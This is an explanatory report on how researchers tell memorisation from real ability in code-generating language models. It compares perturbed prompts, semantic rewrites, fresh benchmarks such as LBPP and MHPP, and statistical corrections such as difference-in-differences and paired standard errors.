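The Cambridge results show that a falling score can be a badly misleading sign of memorisation. At damage level 0.3, the models lost 49% of their successes on questions published after their training and only 5% on the old ones. Treating a drop as evidence of recall would wrongly imply that the models had memorised the new questions. In the fine-tuning experiment on MBPP+, scrambled text also lowered the model's score less after it had memorised the answers.

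Djiré and colleagues may still be right about poems. A model needs the preceding words to continue a poem word for word, so damaging them can stop it from reciting the rest. But it only needs to recognise a familiar programming problem to solve it, and a few words may be enough for that. Small changes to the prompt may therefore cause no drop in performance on a well-memorised problem.

A wrong answer to a perturbed prompt is also easy to explain without memorisation, because models often make mistakes. A correct program for a task that the prompt no longer describes is much harder to explain. The model could have worked out the task from the damaged text or guessed it from a typical opening, but testing it on new problems with the same damage measures how often that works. Whether the model solves any of these new problems matters more here than the size of the difference in success rates.

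In the reverse test, solving an unreadable prompt suggests that a model has memorised the problem, but failing doesn't show that it never saw the problem, because it may need a fair amount of the original text to recall a solution. Deleting a requirement isn't enough to run this test on HumanEval, because the examples can reveal what was deleted. Claude Sonnet 4 still solved 86% of the problems with a requirement missing in Akli and colleagues' experiment, but the prompts kept their examples, and the example for problem 5 shows exactly where the number goes. A proper test would also have to remove the examples and compare HumanEval with newly written problems of the same length and difficulty. Matton and colleagues' `is_happy` prompt comes close to this for a single problem, since it contained none of the definition that the model went on to supply.

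Even a clear success shows only that the model knows the problem. A model that recognises "Reverse Integer" from half a sentence could recall a stored program, or it could write the program itself, as it might for any easy exercise. Sendyka and colleagues' 122 successes are therefore strong evidence that the models had seen those questions, but they don't show how many the models could have solved without having seen them.

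## Problems rewritten to need a different program

A semantic rewrite needs a different program, so a model that answers with the old solution fails. The old solution is still correct for a paraphrase or a prompt with typos, so in the fine-tuning experiment on MBPP+ only the rewrites exposed the model that had memorised the answers.

Rewrites also help show whether a model that has seen a problem could have solved it anyway, which unreadable prompts leave open. If the model writes a correct program for a changed version of the task, it didn't need the stored solution. Passing a rewrite is therefore good evidence of functional generalisation. Failing one is weaker evidence of recall, because the new problem may be harder, its tests may be faulty, or the model may overlook a small change even if it has never seen the original task.

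### How one problem becomes another

For the latest version of their paper, Zhang and colleagues made a rewritten version of every problem in MBPP+ and BigCodeBench. Each rewrite goes through five steps:

1. GPT-5 receives the prompt and the reference solution, and changes one core piece of logic in the solution. It may not add `if` statements, and the function must take the same inputs as before.
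2. GPT-5 writes a prompt for the changed program, keeping the wording as close to the original as it can. It also adjusts the function's name if the old name would mislead.
3. GPT-5 then reviews the result, checking that the prompt matches the program and that the task is about as difficult as the original.
4. The researchers run the new solution against new tests.
5. Four experienced Python programmers review every pair independently, without seeing any model's results. Unless a majority accepts a pair, it goes back for another rewrite.

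MBPP+ task 99 shows how small the change can be:

| | Original | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Give the binary form of a number as a string | Give the same string with the bits in reverse order |
| Function name | `decimal_to_binary` | `decimal_to_binary_rev` |
| Reference solution | `bin(n).replace("0b","")` | `bin(n)[2:][::-1]` |
| Answer for 8 | `'1000'` | `'0001'` |

Python's `bin(8)` returns `'0b1000'`. The program for the original problem removes the `0b`, and the program for the rewritten problem also reverses the remaining digits. A model that reproduces the original program returns `'1000'` for 8 instead of `'0001'` and fails. The tests must include numbers like 8 to detect this, because 5 is 101 in binary, which is the same when reversed.

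Qwen2.5-Coder-32B solved the original task and failed the rewritten one. Zhang and colleagues print both tasks and both reference solutions but not the failed program, so we can't tell whether the model left out the reversal or made some other mistake.

Running the new solution against its tests is a weak check for MBPP+, because the researchers kept the old test inputs and used that same solution to produce the expected answers, so it can hardly fail. In Task 99, for example, `bin` returns `'-0b101'` for −5, which the new reference solution turns into `'101b'`. If the test inputs include a negative number, a sensible program will fail. GPT-5's review mentioned, as a minor point, that the prompt could have ruled out negative numbers.

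The programmers accepted 97.6% of the MBPP+ rewrites and 94.9% of the BigCodeBench rewrites at the first attempt. They rated 91% of the MBPP+ rewrites as similar in difficulty to the originals, 4% as harder and 5% as easier. For BigCodeBench, they rated 79% as similar, 11% as harder and 10% as easier.

### The Harmful Memorization Index

Zhang and colleagues summarise the results in a Harmful Memorization Index (HMI), which multiplies two numbers. One is the average similarity between the model's programs for the rewritten tasks and the solutions to the *original* tasks. Similarity runs from 0 to 1 and is the mean of two scores, one for the tokens that the programs share and one for the structure of their syntax trees. The other number is the relative accuracy drop (RAD):

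$$\text{RAD} = \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy on the rewrites}}{\text{accuracy on the originals}}\right)$$

$$\text{HMI} = \text{average similarity} \times \text{RAD}$$

The product is high only if the model's programs still resemble the old solutions and its score falls. If the programs resemble the old solutions but the score doesn't fall, the model is probably reusing code sensibly.

Here is the calculation for Llama-3.1-8B:

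| Benchmark | Originals solved | Similarity | RAD | HMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ | 55.3% | 0.1486 | 0.0133 | 0.0020 |
| BigCodeBench | 30.8% | 0.2132 | 0.4444 | 0.0947 |

On BigCodeBench, Llama solved 351 of the original problems and 195 of the rewrites, a relative drop of 0.4444 (1 − 195/351). The index is nearly 50 times higher on BigCodeBench than on MBPP+, mostly because this drop is over 30 times larger.

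The similarity score does little to identify recall, because a rewrite changes only one piece of logic and even a correct answer to the new task looks a lot like the old solution. MBPP+ task 279 is to compute the nth decagonal number, 4n² − 3n, and its rewritten version is to compute the nth dodecagonal number, 5n² − 4n. If a programmer writes both formulas in the same style, the correct answer to the new task shares eight of its ten tokens with the old solution.

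The index also mixes up problems, because it multiplies two averages. Suppose two models each solve two original problems, then pass one rewrite and fail the other. These figures are invented:

| Model | Similarity on the rewrite it passed | Similarity on the rewrite it failed | HMI | Per-problem index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the old program when it fails | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Writes something unrelated when it fails | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.20 | 0.00 |

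Both models have an average similarity of 0.4 and a RAD of 0.5, so both score 0.20, although only one repeated an old solution. Zhang and colleagues therefore also calculate a per-problem index. Each problem whose original the model solved gets its similarity score if the model failed the rewrite and zero otherwise, and the index is the average of these values. This is a clear improvement, but a nearly correct attempt at the rewrite can still have as high a similarity score as a recited solution. Running the failed program to check whether it gives the original problem's answers would separate the two much better.

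### Larger models and harder benchmarks

Zhang and colleagues tested six general-purpose Qwen-2.5 models of different sizes:

| Qwen-2.5 model | MBPP+ originals | MBPP+ rewrites | RAD | BigCodeBench originals | BigCodeBench rewrites | RAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 40.2% | 29.4% | 0.270 | 9.5% | 3.3% | – |
| 1.5B | 57.7% | 45.5% | 0.211 | 22.8% | 9.6% | 0.581 |
| 3B | 62.4% | 56.1% | 0.102 | 31.3% | 16.5% | 0.473 |
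| 7B | 68.5% | 62.7% | 0.085 | 38.0% | 19.7% | 0.483 |
| 14B | 70.4% | 67.5% | 0.041 | 39.0% | 24.6% | 0.369 |
| 32B | 75.1% | 77.2% | 0.000 | 44.0% | 27.0% | 0.387 |

The mean RAD is 0.118 on MBPP+ and 0.459 on BigCodeBench. The BigCodeBench mean excludes the smallest model, which solved too few of the original problems. If RAD were measured against GPT-5's rewordings instead of the originals, the means would be about 0.13 and 0.43.

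On MBPP+, the drop shrinks steadily as models get larger and disappears at 32B, where the model solved 292 rewrites and 284 originals. On BigCodeBench, the relative drop is smaller for the larger models, but the gap in points does not shrink, staying between 13 and 18 from 1.5B to 32B.

Earlier studies found that larger models reproduce more of their training data, but the index does not get steadily worse with model size. On BigCodeBench it falls from 0.144 at 1.5B to 0.084 at 14B, then rises to 0.114 at 32B. Similarity to the old solutions often stays high or rises with size, so a study that measured only similarity might conclude that larger models relied more on memory.

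GPT-5 wrote these rewrites in 2025, after Alibaba had released Qwen-2.5, so the 32B model can't have trained on them. It may well have seen MBPP's solutions, but it didn't need them to solve the rewritten MBPP+ problems at the same rate. The result doesn't rule out memorisation, and some of the new tasks are probably common exercises too.

Memorised benchmark solutions don't easily explain the difference between the benchmarks. MBPP has been public since 2021 and BigCodeBench only since 2024, so if memorisation caused the drops, we'd expect the larger drop on MBPP+.

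The Llama models followed the same pattern. Llama-3.1-70B had a RAD of zero on MBPP+ and 0.368 on BigCodeBench, and the newer Llama-4 Maverick had 0.031 and 0.395.

### Which changes cause the most trouble

Zhang and colleagues sorted the rewrites by the kind of change. These are the results for the 14B Qwen model on the four kinds with at least 50 problems in both benchmarks:

| Change | Example | MBPP+ originals | MBPP+ rewrites | BigCodeBench originals | BigCodeBench rewrites |
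|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component swap | `sum` becomes `max` | 75.0% | 71.2% | 38.2% | 26.7% |
| Constraint change | A loop takes every second item | 64.0% | 48.8% | 40.5% | 27.0% |
| Data transformation | Take logarithms first | 70.7% | 65.5% | 39.7% | 21.8% |
| Logic reversal | `max` becomes `min` | 72.1% | 80.9% | 44.0% | 28.0% |

On MBPP+, changing the constraints caused the largest drop in performance, and reversing the logic caused none. A model that reproduced memorised solutions should have failed the reversed tasks too, since the old answers are wrong for them. Perhaps a reversed task is often another familiar exercise. Finding the smallest number in a list is as common as finding the largest, whereas few people write a function that skips every second item. If so, the drop depends partly on how familiar the new task is. On BigCodeBench, all four kinds of change caused large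 drops, and transforming the data caused the largest.

The groups are small. The 86 constraint changes on MBPP+ cost this model 13 problems, and the 68 logic reversals gained it 6.

### What further training does to the index

Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned models on four fifths of BigCodeBench and tested them on the remaining 228 tasks. Some models trained on the reference solutions. Others used PPO, a form of reinforcement learning, and received a reward only when a program passed all its tests. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B, with the numbers of solved tasks worked out from the published rates:

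| Training | Originals solved | Rewrites solved | Similarity | RAD | HMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59 | 37 | 0.192 | 0.373 | 0.072 |
| Reference solutions | 63 | 35 | 0.409 | 0.444 | 0.182 |
| Reward for passing tests | 61 | 39 | 0.222 | 0.360 | 0.080 |

Training on reference solutions made the index two and a half times as high, although the model solved only two fewer rewrites. Most of the increase came from similarity, which more than doubled. The model probably learned to write in the style of BigCodeBench's solutions, so its programs resembled them even on tasks it had not trained on.

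The index kept rising with further training, from 0.154 at an early checkpoint of Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B to 0.222 at a late one, while accuracy on the held-out originals rose from 36.0% to 42.5%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that training on solutions makes models more accurate but more brittle, and that PPO offers a better balance. That may be right, but a difference of two to four rewrites in the Llama experiment is weak support.

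The fine-tuning data didn't contain the tested problems, so this experiment also shows that the index can more than double without the model memorising them. The researchers acknowledge this and attribute the rise to greater reliance on learned patterns or less ability to adapt.

### Harder problems, new tests or a failure to adapt

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a high index doesn't show that a problem was in the training data. Evidence of that has to come from other tests, such as the recitation test in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*.

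The programmers' ratings count against the most obvious rival explanation, that the new problems are harder. They rated about 125 of the 1,140 BigCodeBench rewrites as harder, but the 32B Qwen model solved 194 fewer rewrites than originals. Even if it had solved all 125 originals and failed all their rewrites, about 69 of the lost problems would be unexplained, and the rewrites rated as easier should have raised its score.

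A rewritten task can be as easy as the original for a person but harder for a model. A programmer who can convert a number to binary can easily reverse the result, but a model has probably seen the conversion thousands of times and the reversed version rarely.

Llama 3.1's results suggest that much of the drop on BigCodeBench has a cause other than memorised benchmark solutions. Meta gives December 2023 as the cut-off for the model's pretraining data, and BigCodeBench appeared in June 2024. Llama-3.1-8B is therefore very unlikely to have memorised the benchmark's solutions, yet it solved 44% fewer of the rewritten problems than of the originals. Its training data may have included similar code, since BigCodeBench tasks use popular libraries in ordinary ways.

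The tests are another possible cause of the lower scores. BigCodeBench rewrites come with newly written tests, and if these are stricter than the originals, or check details that the prompt leaves out, every model's score will fall. The programmers compared prompts, solutions and difficulty, so they may have missed this. MBPP+ rewrites keep the old inputs, which may partly explain their smaller drops.

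Finally, a model may miss the change and write the usual program. This differs from reciting a benchmark solution, because the usual program could come from any of thousands of textbooks and repositories. In *Evaluating the Generalization Capabilities of Large Language Models on Code Reasoning*, Yang, Vasilakis and colleagues (2025) studied this error with a different task. They had ten models predict a program's output for a given input, before and after one small change to the program. If `a + b` becomes `a - b`, for example, the right output for 5 and 3 changes from 8 to 2. A model that still answers 8 has *reverted* to the original program.

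They used three sources of programs:

- **Common functions**, such as sorting and searching, written by a language model. Older models did well on the originals but badly on the changed versions, and often reverted.
- **Random programs** in a small language built for the experiment, which were almost certainly new to the models. Each model did about equally well on the originals and the changed versions, and rarely reverted.
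- **LeetCode contest solutions.** Older models did much worse on the changed versions and often reverted.

The random programs provide a control that Zhang and colleagues' design lacks. Changing a program didn't make it harder in itself, so the drop on common functions probably came from their familiarity. The control is imperfect because the older models did badly on the random programs even before the change, so their scores had less room to fall.

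The newest models in the study, the reasoning models QwQ, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, were nearly perfect on the common functions and the random programs, and lost little accuracy on changed LeetCode programs. When the researchers let them choose between the two versions of a common function, they still preferred the original. They recognised the original but could also reason about the changed version. If the same holds for writing code, semantic rewrites will reveal little memorisation in strong models, even those that have memorised the benchmark.

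### Variants that keep the difficulty about the same

Chen, Pusarla and Ray argue against semantic rewrites because a lower score on new problems could mean either that the model is weak or that the problems are harder. Their DyCodeEval variants, which exposed the contaminated Llama models, therefore change only the story and keep the old solution. Constant difficulty is an advantage, but a model that recognises the original problem can still pass with the old solution.

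*Top Leaderboard Ranking = Top Coding Proficiency, Always?* (Xia, Deng and Zhang, 2024) introduced EvoEval, a set of HumanEval problems that GPT-4 rewrote following several different instructions. Some instructions changed the program required, and others changed only the wording. GPT-4 then wrote a solution and tests for each new problem, and later a second solution. If the two solutions disagreed on any test input, GPT-4 revised the description and tried again. The researchers checked every problem by hand.

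The *Subtle* set has 100 problems in which GPT-4 changed or inverted one small requirement. For instance, one HumanEval problem is to count the vowels in a word, and the new version is to count only the lowercase ones. Xia and colleagues say these problems are roughly as difficult as the originals.

They report that, averaged over 51 models, the score on this set was 5.0% lower than on HumanEval as a whole, but 24.0% lower than on the 100 original problems that were rewritten. The 24.0% figure is the right one because those 100 problems were easier than the rest of HumanEval, so comparing with the whole benchmark hides most of the drop. It is about twice the average drop that Zhang and colleagues found on MBPP+.

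Recall of HumanEval could explain a drop of this size, though nobody measured whether the new problems were equally hard. Xia and colleagues also compared each model's score on the Subtle set with its HumanEval score. Models trained to follow instructions scored 7.6% lower on the Subtle set, while base models scored less than 1% lower. The researchers see this as a possible sign of memorisation or contamination. It could also mean that instruction-trained models more readily assume the usual version of a task, since much of their training consists of standard exercises.

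In *The “Question Neighbourhood” Approach for Systematic Evaluation of Code-Generating LLMs*, Honarvar, Rei and Donaldson built the Turbulence benchmark from their own question templates instead of public problems. They wrote 60 templates with blanks for numbers or strings, and filled in each one 100 times. One template asks for the sum of the even numbers in a list from index p1 to index p2. Only the values change, so the difficulty should stay the same, but a program written for one pair of values is wrong for another. Two experienced programmers tried out an instance of every template, and the researchers then reworded ten templates and corrected the tests for ten.

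Each of 22 models answered all 6,000 questions five times at each of two temperatures. The best models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had a median per-template accuracy above 95%, but did unusually badly on 9 to 14 of the 60 templates. Many models solved some versions of a question and failed others that differed only in a number. One awkward version asks for the elements between index 0 and index 1, excluding both, so the right answer is always an empty list.

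Turbulence has no public originals, so it cannot show a drop in scores from original to variant, but it is useful here as a control. Its questions were written for the benchmark and kept offline until after the experiments, so the models could not have memorised them. The models still failed close neighbours of problems they had solved. Such failures can therefore happen without contamination, and a single failed rewrite is very weak evidence of memorisation.

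HumanEval-T, described in *Addressing Data Leakage in HumanEval Using Combinatorial Test Design* (Bradbury and More, 2024), turns HumanEval tasks into templates that can each produce many concrete tasks. It uses combinatorial test design, a software-testing method for choosing a small number of combinations that cover the possibilities well. If a template has three blanks with three options each, nine well-chosen combinations out of the 27 include every pair of options. The tasks from one template have to differ enough that a leaked solution is little help, but be similar enough to replace one another in a benchmark. These aims conflict because tasks that differ less are more likely to be equally difficult.

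### Variants that make the problem harder

Xia and colleagues' other sets show how much a drop can grow when the new problem asks for more. In *Difficult* problems, GPT-4 added requirements or steps of reasoning. In *Combine* problems, it merged two HumanEval problems into one. Here are the scores for four models:

| Model | HumanEval | Subtle | Difficult | Combine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 | 82.3% | 81% | 50% | 42% |
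| ChatGPT | 76.8% | 70% | 33% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B, instruction-trained | 78.0% | 67% | 47% | 31% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B, base | 50.6% | 47% | 26% | 11% |

Compared with HumanEval, average performance fell by 58.7% on Difficult, 78.1% on Combine and 39.4% over all five sets of changed tasks. Xia and colleagues treat the overall figure as a sign that models may be overfitted to HumanEval, but much of it measures the difficulty that GPT-4 added. Two requirements are harder to meet than one, even for a programmer who has never seen HumanEval. GPT-4 solved 50 of the 93 Combine tasks for which it had solved both parent problems.

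Xia and colleagues also split 50 HumanEval problems into two smaller problems each. GPT-4 had solved 47 of the original 50, but it failed one of the two parts for ten of those. Greater difficulty is a less natural explanation here, because each part should be easier than the whole. A model that has memorised the answer to the whole problem might well fail a part of it. But GPT-4 had to solve both parts, and a model that solves 90% of small problems would solve both only about 81% of the time, close to GPT-4's 79%.

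In *AlgoBench*, Song, Cai and Zhao (2026) deliberately make the problems harder. They started with 300 contest problems and had a language model draft changed versions. One original problem gives a fixed list of numbers and asks for the sums of many different stretches of it. The usual method stores running totals, so each sum takes one subtraction. In the changed version, the numbers change between questions and the program must report the largest number in a stretch. Running totals don't help with this, and a good solution needs a much more complicated data structure.

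A new problem enters the benchmark only if the old reference solution fails its tests, by giving a wrong answer or by running out of time or memory. The new solution must also give the same output as a slow but reliable program on at least 1,000 random small inputs. Of 1,212 candidates, 598 passed all the checks.

Five older models solved 85.1% of the source problems on average and 53.6% of the changed ones. GPT-5.4 fell from 92.3% to 55.8%, and Claude Opus 4.5 from 86.5% to 56.5%. These figures are uncertain, however, because the five older models lost an average of only 16.0 points on the 11 problems that Song and colleagues describe as fully verified. GPT-4o scored 72.7% on both versions of those 11, but 50.0% on the changed problems in the main comparison.

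Relative to each design's own baseline, the average drops are:

| Variant | What changes | Difficulty | Average relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, MBPP+ | One piece of logic | Similar for 91% of problems | 12% |
| Zhang and colleagues, BigCodeBench | One piece of logic | Similar for 79% of problems | 46% |
| EvoEval, Subtle | One small requirement | Roughly the same | 24% |
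| EvoEval, Difficult | Added requirements or steps | Harder | 59% |
| EvoEval, Combine | Two problems merged | Harder | 78% |
| AlgoBench, main comparison | A different algorithm | Harder | 37% |
| AlgoBench, 11 verified problems | A different algorithm | Harder | 20% |

Song and colleagues have evidence that models reuse old solutions. They classified 400 of GPT-4o's failed programs by hand and found that 42.3% used the algorithm from the source problem, while only 9.0% failed because of ordinary coding mistakes. This tests for memorisation much more directly than a similarity score does, but a model could misapply a textbook algorithm like running totals without having seen the particular contest problem.

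In another experiment, the prompt included the most similar source problem. Gemini 2.5 Flash then solved 63.6% of the changed problems instead of 45.0%, but the rate at which it wrongly used the old algorithm rose from 3.6% to 30.0%. For Claude Haiku 4.5, that rate fell from 22.7% to 12.1%. Seeing a related problem can therefore both help and mislead a model, and the balance varies between models.

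Their most useful comparison for estimating recall sorts the problems by the year of the source. These are GPT-4o's scores:

| Year of the source problem | Originals | Changed versions | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 82.4% | 44.2% | 38.2 |
| 2024 | 63.8% | 40.7% | 23.1 |

Song and colleagues treat the gap as a measure of how much memorisation may contribute to the score. But OpenAI gives October 2023 as GPT-4o's knowledge cut-off, so the model is unlikely to have seen the 2024 problems in training, and the 23-point gap on them probably comes from the harder tasks. The gap is 15 points larger on the 2020 problems, and this extra part is much more likely to come from exposure. This inference depends on the changes having made old and new problems harder by the same amount, which the nearly flat scores on the changed versions make plausible but don't prove.

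## How large the gap is and what it can prove

Models usually score lower on altered problems than on the originals, but the size of the gap is weak evidence of memorisation by itself. Rewording MBPP+ hardly changed the average score, while new problems in the style of HumanEval halved it. Either result could come from models that had memorised most of the benchmark or from models that had never seen it. To separate memory from difficulty, researchers need to compare against a model, or a set of problems, for which recall is impossible.

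### The gaps side by side

The table gives average results for each type of variant. The fresh problems are LBPP (Less Basic Python Problems), 161 problems by Matton and colleagues, and MHPP, 210 problems by Dai and colleagues. The gap is the average score on the originals minus the average on the variants. The relative drop is the gap divided by the average original score, so it can differ a little from the mean of each model's own drop. For the MBPP+ rewrites, the relative drop is 10%, while the mean RAD was 12%.

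| Variant type | Benchmark | Models | Source and year | Gap in points | Relative drop | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra tests | HumanEval, HumanEval+ | 5 small open models | Yin and colleagues, 2026 | 7.1 | 10% | A |
| Extra tests | MBPP, MBPP+ | The same 5 | Yin and colleagues, 2026 | 10.7 | 15% | A |
| Paraphrase | MBPP+ | 6 Qwen-2.5 models | Zhang and colleagues, 2025 | −1.1 | −2% | B |
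| Paraphrase | BigCodeBench | 5 Qwen-2.5 models | Zhang and colleagues, 2025 | 1.9 | 5% | C |
| Paraphrase, vaguer words | HumanEval | 10 models | Akli and colleagues, 2026 | 3.9 | 5% | D |
| Surface perturbation, typos | HumanEval | The same 10 | Akli and colleagues, 2026 | 1.1 | 2% | D |
| Surface perturbation, worst case | HumanEval | CodeGen-16B-mono | Wang and colleagues, 2022 | 17.7 | 58% | – |
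| Semantic rewrite | MBPP+ | 6 Qwen-2.5 models | Zhang and colleagues, 2025 | 6.0 | 10% | B |
| Semantic rewrite | BigCodeBench | 5 Qwen-2.5 models | Zhang and colleagues, 2025 | 15.5 | 44% | C |
| Semantic rewrite, Subtle | 100 HumanEval problems | 51 models | Xia and colleagues, 2024 | – | 24% | – |
| Semantic rewrite, harder | AlgoBench | 5 older models | Song and colleagues, 2026 | 31.5 | 37% | – |
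| Fresh problems | HumanEval, LBPP | 28 models | Matton and colleagues, 2024 | 33.3 | 51% | E |
| Fresh problems | MBPP, LBPP | The same 28 | Matton and colleagues, 2024 | 23.5 | 42% | E |
| Fresh problems | HumanEval, MHPP | GPT-4o | Dai and colleagues, 2024 | 39.9 | 44% | – |

Only rows with the same letter are comparable, because they come from one experiment with the same models. In group B, the models' scores did not drop when problems were reworded, but they fell 6 points on new tasks. In group C, the gap was 1.9 points with new wording and 15.5 points with new tasks.

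Comparisons between groups are misleading. AlgoBench's gap is five times that of the MBPP+ rewrites, mainly because its new problems need harder algorithms. The gap in the worst-case row is large because a model had to solve every perturbed version of a problem. The choice of variants also affects the gap. *PPM* (2024), which automatically alters the meaning of HumanEval and MBPP problems, presents the sharp drop in scores as a strength of its method. Variants chosen to lower scores will produce a large gap whatever the models have memorised.

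The same drop in points can also be a larger or smaller relative drop, depending on the starting score. On BigCodeBench, the average score was 35% on the originals and 15.5 points lower on the rewrites, a relative drop of 44%. The same loss from an average of 75% would be a relative drop of 21%. Relative drops become erratic when the starting score is very low, so Zhang and colleagues report one only for models that solve at least 10% of the originals and at least 50 problems.

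### Subtracting the gap that memory can't explain

Suppose that a model has seen the solutions to a benchmark and loses 12 points on the variants. Another model, which has never seen the benchmark, loses 8 points on them. These figures are invented:

| Model | Original problems | Variants | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed | 80% | 68% | 12 |
| Unexposed | 60% | 52% | 8 |
| Difference | | | 4 |

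The unexposed model has nothing to recall, so its 8 points must come from something else, such as harder tasks or vaguer prompts. If that something costs the exposed model 8 points as well, memory explains the remaining 4:

$$\text{memory effect} = \text{gap of the exposed model} - \text{gap of the unexposed model}$$

Economists call this a difference-in-differences. It assumes that the variants lower both models' scores equally, which could mean by the same number of points or by the same proportion. The unexposed model kept 52/60 of its score, or about 87%. If every model keeps 87% of the score it would get without memorisation, the exposed model's 68% on the variants corresponds to 78.5% on the originals, and memorisation added only 1.5 points. The choice between points and proportions matters less when the two models have similar scores.

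The same subtraction works with one model and two groups of problems, one it may have seen and one it can't have seen. Song and colleagues' results for GPT-4o allow this, with the 2020 problems as the exposed group and the 2024 problems as the unexposed group. The subtraction leaves 15 points.

We can check the method on models that researchers contaminated on purpose, because we know their true gain, which is the contaminated model's score on the original problems minus the clean model's. The Llama rows below come from the DyCodeEval experiment, which set each problem in a new story, and the Qwen rows come from the fine-tuning experiment on MBPP+.

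| Model | Variant | Gap, contaminated | Gap, clean | Estimated memory effect | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | New story | 69 | 5 | 64 | 60 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | New story | 64 | 4 | 60 | 53 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Semantic rewrite | 51 | 17 | 34 | 33 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Paraphrase | 2 | −1 | 3 | 33 |

With new stories and semantic rewrites, the estimate is close to the truth but slightly too high, because the contaminated models also became a little worse at the variants. With paraphrases, it recovers only 3 of the 33 points, even after subtracting a control, because the contaminated model could still use its stored programs on the reworded prompts. The design therefore needs variants on which stored programs don't help.

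A cleaner comparison uses two models that differ only in whether their training data contained the test. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, reanalysed such a pair from the Hubble collection. Both models have 8 billion parameters and were trained on 500 billion tokens, but one model's data also included multiple-choice questions with their answers, copied up to 256 times.

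On questions with 16 copies, the contaminated model beat its twin by 18.6 points. On questions with no copies, it trailed by 2.2 points for reasons unrelated to memorisation, so 16 copies added about 21 points. A single copy added about 1 point and 256 copies about 40. These numbers probably overstate how much the same number of copies would raise MBPP scores, because a multiple-choice answer is much easier to memorise than a program.

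*The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* found a much smaller effect on MBPP itself. After post-training, the contaminated models were ahead of their clean copies by more than 2%, and by 4% for the smallest, Qwen2.5-0.5B. Differences this small are hard to tell from chance on a benchmark of a few hundred problems.

### Sampling error and scores near the ceiling

A score on 164 problems is an estimate of how a model would do on many more problems of the same kind. If *p* is the score and *n* the number of problems, the standard error is

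$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either side of the score:

| Benchmark | Problems | Score | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ | 378 | 75% | 2.2 points | ± 4.4 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 90% | 2.3 points | ± 4.6 |
| LBPP | 161 | 50% | 3.9 points | ± 7.7 |
| EvoEval, Subtle | 100 | 75% | 4.3 points | ± 8.5 |
| BigCodeBench | 1,140 | 40% | 1.5 points | ± 2.8 |

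The errors add up when we subtract scores. If the invented example used 378 problems and all four scores were independent, the memory effect of 4 points would have a standard error of 4.8 points, so it could easily be zero. Zhang and Stadie use 2.8 standard errors as the smallest effect a study can be expected to detect. By that rule, detecting the 4 points would take about 4,200 problems, eleven times as many as MBPP+ has.

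Pairing reduces the error. Suppose that a model's score on 378 problems falls from 75% to 70% after rewording. If we treat the two scores as separate samples, the 5-point gap has a standard error of 3.2 points and could be luck. But each reworded problem has its own original, so we can count the changes. If the model lost 30 problems and gained 11, then 337 results didn't change, and only the 41 that did contribute to the error. With *b* problems lost and *c* gained,

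$$\text{SE of the gap} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

The paired standard error is 1.7 points, so the gap is now three standard errors from zero. Researchers should therefore publish the number of problems lost and gained as well as the two scores. Pairing helps less with semantic rewrites, because success on one task is a weaker predictor of success on a different one. Pairing is impossible for fresh problems, which have no originals.

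The formula is also unreliable for scores near 100%. It gives ERNIE-5.5-Flash's perfect HumanEval score a standard error of zero, but a model that solves 98% of such problems in the long run would get all 164 right about once in 27 tries.

Memorisation also can't raise a model's score much if the score would be high without it. If a model would solve 97% of HumanEval without having seen it, memorising every solution can add at most 3 points, or five problems. For the strongest models of 2026, the effect of memorisation on HumanEval scores is therefore almost guaranteed to be small, however much they have memorised.

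Real differences between models also shrink when scores are near the maximum. Jain, Han and colleagues (2024) found in *LiveCodeBench* that GPT-4-Turbo led the open model DeepSeek-Instruct-33B by 4.3 points on HumanEval+ and by 16.2 points on their own newer, harder contest problems. DeepSeek's exposure to HumanEval may account for part of the difference between these leads, but an easy test would shrink the lead even if neither model had seen it.

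### New problems and the objection that they are harder

Writing new problems is the most direct way to rule out recall. Matton and colleagues had programmers with competition experience write LBPP from scratch or with ideas from textbooks that weren't freely available online. Reviewers rejected about a third of the suggestions because they were unoriginal, too easy or unclear. These are the scores of six models and the average for all 28:

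| Model | HumanEval | MBPP | LBPP | Gap from HumanEval | Gap from MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88% | 78% | 64% | 24 | 14 |
| GPT-4o | 90% | 80% | 63% | 27 | 17 |
| Mistral Large | 92% | 74% | 50% | 42 | 24 |
| Llama 3 70B | 82% | 67% | 49% | 33 | 18 |
| Codestral 22B | 82% | 48% | 40% | 42 | 8 |
| Command R+ | 65% | 61% | 22% | 43 | 39 |
| Average of 28 | 65.8% | 56.0% | 32.5% | 33.3 | 23.5 |

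Most of this gap probably comes from LBPP's greater difficulty. The programmers had to write problems that a strong in-house model couldn't solve, so LBPP would be harder than HumanEval even if no model had ever seen HumanEval. One problem that no model solved requires simulating random card draws until their sum reaches a given value, then finding the median number of cards drawn, whereas HumanEval's easiest problem is to find the length of a string.

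Choosing problems that one model fails also penalises related models. Matton and colleagues work at Cohere, and Cohere's four models lost an average of 37 points between HumanEval and LBPP, while the other 24 models lost 33. The difference is small but in the expected direction.

MHPP shows that difficulty alone can produce a large gap in scores. Dai and colleagues examined the mistakes of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and DeepSeek Coder on HumanEval, sorted them into seven kinds of challenge, and had annotators write 30 new problems for each kind. GPT-3.5 solved 39.6% of the problems that introduce new definitions and 13.0% of those with many steps or constraints. Both groups were new to the model, so recall can't explain the 27-point difference, which is larger than the average gap between MBPP and LBPP.

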